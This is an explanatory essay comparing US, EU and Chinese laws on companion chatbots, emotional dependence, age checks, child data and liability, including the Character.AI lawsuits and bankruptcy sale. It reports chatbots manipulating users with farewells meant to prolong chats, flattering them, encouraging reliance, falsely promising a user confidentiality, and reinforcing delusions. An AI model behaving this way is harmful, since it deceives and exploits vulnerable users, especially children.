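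SB 1119 avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety. It requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from claiming emotions, expressing romantic interest in a child, offering disproportionate flattery, discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child must spend money to keep the relationship going, or "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". By default, companies must turn off memory and push notifications for children and limit children's use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, though the memory rule allows some leeway for those aged 16 and 17.

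A company can defend itself in California by showing that it tested its chatbot and fixed the problems it found. In New York, a single flattering reply could be a violation under the law's wording. Connecticut forbids offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. That standard is hard for any language model to meet, since a persistent user can get almost any model to misbehave occasionally. California's governor vetoed a bill similar to Connecticut's law in 2025, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

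#### Europe's ban on manipulation

The AI Act also protects adults. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

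The ban would probably not cover the companion that tells a user at bedtime it has "one more thing" to say. The message may well be manipulative, but an eighty-second delay is hardly significant harm. A regulator would have to show that many such delays added up to significant harm.

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a more direct rule, Article 14 of its KIDS Act, which would cover AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to Roeingh (2026) in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*. By default, they could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations except for safety. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal. Members of Parliament had already called for a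 minimum age of 16 to use AI companions without parental consent, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

Roeingh points out that Article 14 does not expressly mention training. A company might remove every feature designed to create a bond and still have a model that learned to be warm and agreeable from people's ratings.

#### China's rules on dependence

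China's rules, issued by its internet regulator and four other government bodies, address dependence in adults as well as children. According to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026), they cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" but not task-oriented ones such as customer service and education. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a prominent alert that the content comes from an AI. The provider must also remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use.

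If a user asks to end the service, the provider must stop at once and may not keep them talking. This rule covers the manipulative farewells that De Freitas's team found. It is also easier to enforce than the rule on dependence, because an inspector can test it by typing a goodbye and reading the reply.

### Finding out who is a child

SB 243 imposes extra duties only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. The newer laws remove that incentive. Under SB 1119, a company must either determine users' ages through methods specified in state law, such as a signal from the phone's operating system, or give every user the protections for children.

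S9051B similarly treats every user as a child until the company has determined otherwise. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" is not enough. The company must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. It must then delete the information used to check age, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

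California seems to have accidentally created a gap in its protections for children. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties to known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, when most California laws signed in 2026 take effect. But the new bill's own rules on chatbot behaviour and time limits don't start until 1 July. For six months, California could have fewer protections for children than it has now, although companies may keep the reminders SB 243 requires.

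### Advertising and personal data

From July 2027, SB 1119 will forbid companies from using personal information from children's chats to target adverts at them, or from selling that information. Companies may still use a child's age, rough location and expressed interest in a product during the current session. For example, if a 15-year-old says she wants running shoes, the app can show her a labelled advert for them, but if she says she hates her body, it can't use that to show her adverts for diet pills.

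Members of Congress have proposed banning chatbot advertising to minors nationwide, but no such ban has become law. The concerns listed in the findings of the *Youth AI Privacy Act*, a Senate bill, include teenagers disclosing intimate details to chatbots and a third of teenagers choosing an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm to children, make money from engagement and use what people tell the chatbots. Such an inquiry isn't an accusation of lawbreaking, but the FTC can use it to obtain internal records that outside researchers never see. Those records could show whether the companies know how their chatbots respond when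 users say goodbye.

Adults have fewer specific protections. Ordinary consumer law forbids companies from disguising adverts, but none of the laws described here imposes the duty of loyalty that Erickson proposes.

General privacy law can be a stronger tool. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had not checked ages, even though the company said minors could not use the app. The authority did not have to show that any user had become attached to or dependent on a companion.

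### Liability after harm

SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. SB 1119 lets children and parents sue for actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Public prosecutors can also seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

Only New York's attorney general can enforce S9051B. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. An earlier version also let individuals sue for punitive damages. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* said this would expose companies to unquantifiable risk.

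People can also sue under older laws. In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI over his relationship with one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

Her ruling did not decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death, and no jury will, because Character.AI settled this case and those of several other families in 2026 for undisclosed sums (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*). The settlements presumably helped the families, but they gave other courts no guidance on how to prove that a chatbot caused a death.

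States can avoid part of that problem by suing over deception. They can win a consumer protection case by showing that a company misled the public about safety, even if they can't prove what caused a particular death. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 argue that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has strong protections for teenagers and that policy should apply to the whole industry.

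### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company, once worth more than $1 billion, had large legal bills and spent more on running its chatbots than it earned. On 2 December it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won its app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives a lower figure because it counts only cash. Disney is paying another $20 million, partly for a licence to use some of the company's intellectual property. The court still has to approve the sale.

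The buyer was formed on 13 November. According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure, which showed that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. State attorneys general say the data for sale covers more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The data contains users' chats with characters that acted as their friends, therapists and lovers.

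Some users had reason to expect privacy. When consumer groups tested the app, a character posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The company argues that its privacy policy already allows it to transfer user data in a sale. But few people read privacy policies, and someone confiding in a therapist character would more likely rely on what the character said.

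Thirty-nine states, Washington, D.C., and the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that on 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. A week later, the draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the states wanted for user data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Later in November, 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale.

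The company now says that it will transfer adults' data with the platform, but not the accounts or data of under-18s. This is a real concession, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18. A 15-year-old who gave a false birth year may count as an adult, and his chats would go to the new owner. If the company trained its models on children's conversations, deleting those conversations would not remove what the models had learned from them. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until the court knew how the company had built the models.

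SB 1119's ban on selling children's chat data will take effect more than six months too late to cover this sale. It is also unclear whether the ban would apply when a company sells its whole business.

### When an assistant becomes an adult's confidant

Most emotional use happens on general-purpose assistants, and most of it is by adults, so the laws should also be judged by how they handle an adult using a general-purpose assistant. Suppose the woman with the tense email is 34 and, six months later, confides in the same assistant for twenty minutes most nights. She no longer feels better afterwards, and she has stopped ringing her sister. She knows the assistant is software and has never mentioned suicide.

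| Where she lives | Does the law cover the assistant? | What it does for her |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably, under SB 243 | Requires a suicide protocol, which she never triggers |
| New York | Yes under S9051B, and probably under the 2025 law if it remembers her and asks about her feelings | Requires an AI notice. S9051B limits memory and flattery only until she shows she is an adult |
| European Union | Yes | Bans seriously harmful manipulation, and lets her see her data and ask for its deletion |
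| China | Only if it counts as a companion service | Requires an alert if she shows signs of excessive dependence |

California's SB 243 probably covers her assistant. The assistant remembers her quarrel and asks about it on Friday, so it can surely sustain a relationship, and she doesn't use it only for work. This is uncertain because SB 243 was written with companion chatbots in mind, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure whether the law applies to general-purpose products. The CHAT Act, a proposed federal law, would probably not cover her assistant, because it is limited to systems whose primary purpose is companionship or something similar, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

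Only China's rules address what has gone wrong, but the remedy they require is to tell her something she already knows. Her twenty-minute conversations would never trigger the two-hour reminder. In the United States, she could go on talking to an assistant instead of to her sister even if it complied with every state law described in detail here.

#### Defining and proving dependence

Lawmakers use different words for dependence, and none marks a clear boundary. China's rules refer to signs of "excessive dependence", the KIDS Act refers to design "likely to create emotional dependencies", and SB 1119 refers to encouraging reliance. Roeingh notes that a child may return to the same companion and find comfort in it without obvious harm, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The retired man and the student might both talk to a chatbot every evening,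 so a legal test based on hours of use could not distinguish between them.

A provider also has to predict dependence. It could test thousands of single replies and find nothing wrong, because the problem appears only over months. The KIDS Act would therefore require an assessment before release and monitoring afterward. It would exempt micro and small enterprises from the monitoring, although some companion apps come from such companies.

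If the woman sued, she would have to show that she had become dependent and that the assistant's design had caused it. The dependence might have another cause, for example if her sister had moved abroad in the third month. The UK trial by Kirk's team suggests that causation would be hard to prove. Its figures imply that if about 25 in 100 users of a relationship-seeking chatbot come to want it more while liking it less, 21 of them would have done so with a relationship-avoiding one too. The chatbot's style would have caused the change in only the other four, or roughly one in six of those affected. US civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, and one in six is well below that standard.

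Her case could be much stronger if her own conversations contained evidence that the trial's averages can't provide, such as the assistant telling her that her sister would never understand her as well as it did.

SB 1119 takes the more workable approach because it forbids certain conduct, so a prosecutor can act without proof of dependence. An inspector can tell from a transcript whether a chatbot encouraged a child to rely on it. But a company can remove that encouragement and still have a product that people can't stop using.

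### Objections to the new rules

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed New York's bill, arguing that its "vague and subjective definitions" would discourage useful products for young people (Sepe, 2026, *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*). After the governor signed it, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). If a child tells a chatbot about being bullied, the reply "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could be encouragement or illegal flattery.

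If a chatbot has a million conversations with minors and flatters them in one in a thousand, its company could face 1,000 violations and up to $25 million in fines. The attorney general can write clearer rules and is unlikely to pursue a company over a kind remark to a bullied child, but companies shouldn't have to rely on her restraint. California's "reasonable measures" standard is better for flattery, which no developer can eliminate, while New York's stricter standard makes more sense for sexual content or telling a child to keep secrets.

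The same trade group wanted the law to protect only children under 13. That would have excluded both Sewell Setzer, who was 14, and Adam Raine, who was 16.

Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, also says the law's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. A ban on outputs framed as personal opinions looks especially vulnerable, because it singles out a kind of expression. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, but that case concerned sexual material that states may keep from children, not opinions expressed by a chatbot.

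Supporters can reply that these laws regulate how a product works, and that a chatbot has no opinions of its own to express. The Florida judge's ruling gives this argument some support, but it was preliminary and the case then settled. The rules on turning off notifications and limiting memory are more likely to survive a challenge than the ban on opinions, because they don't restrict what a chatbot may discuss.

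Other critics defend the user's freedom to choose. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) argues that companions let people try out sides of their personality they wouldn't show in public, and that states could pass strict rules before anyone understands the benefits. This is a good argument for adults, and most US rules leave them free to have a flattering or romantic companion. But under S9051B, adults in New York must first go through an age check, and anonymity is one of the main reasons people confide in chatbots. Companies must offer a check that doesn't require government identification or one that keeps the user anonymous, which partly addresses this concern if they make that option easy to find.

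Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's main AI platforms, have suspended their customisable characters, including virtual romantic partners and recreations of dead relatives, even for adults. The rules, as Yang describes them, call for alerts and reminders but do not ban such characters. A company that can't tell a healthy attachment from a harmful one may find it safest to withdraw the product from everyone, including people it doesn't harm.
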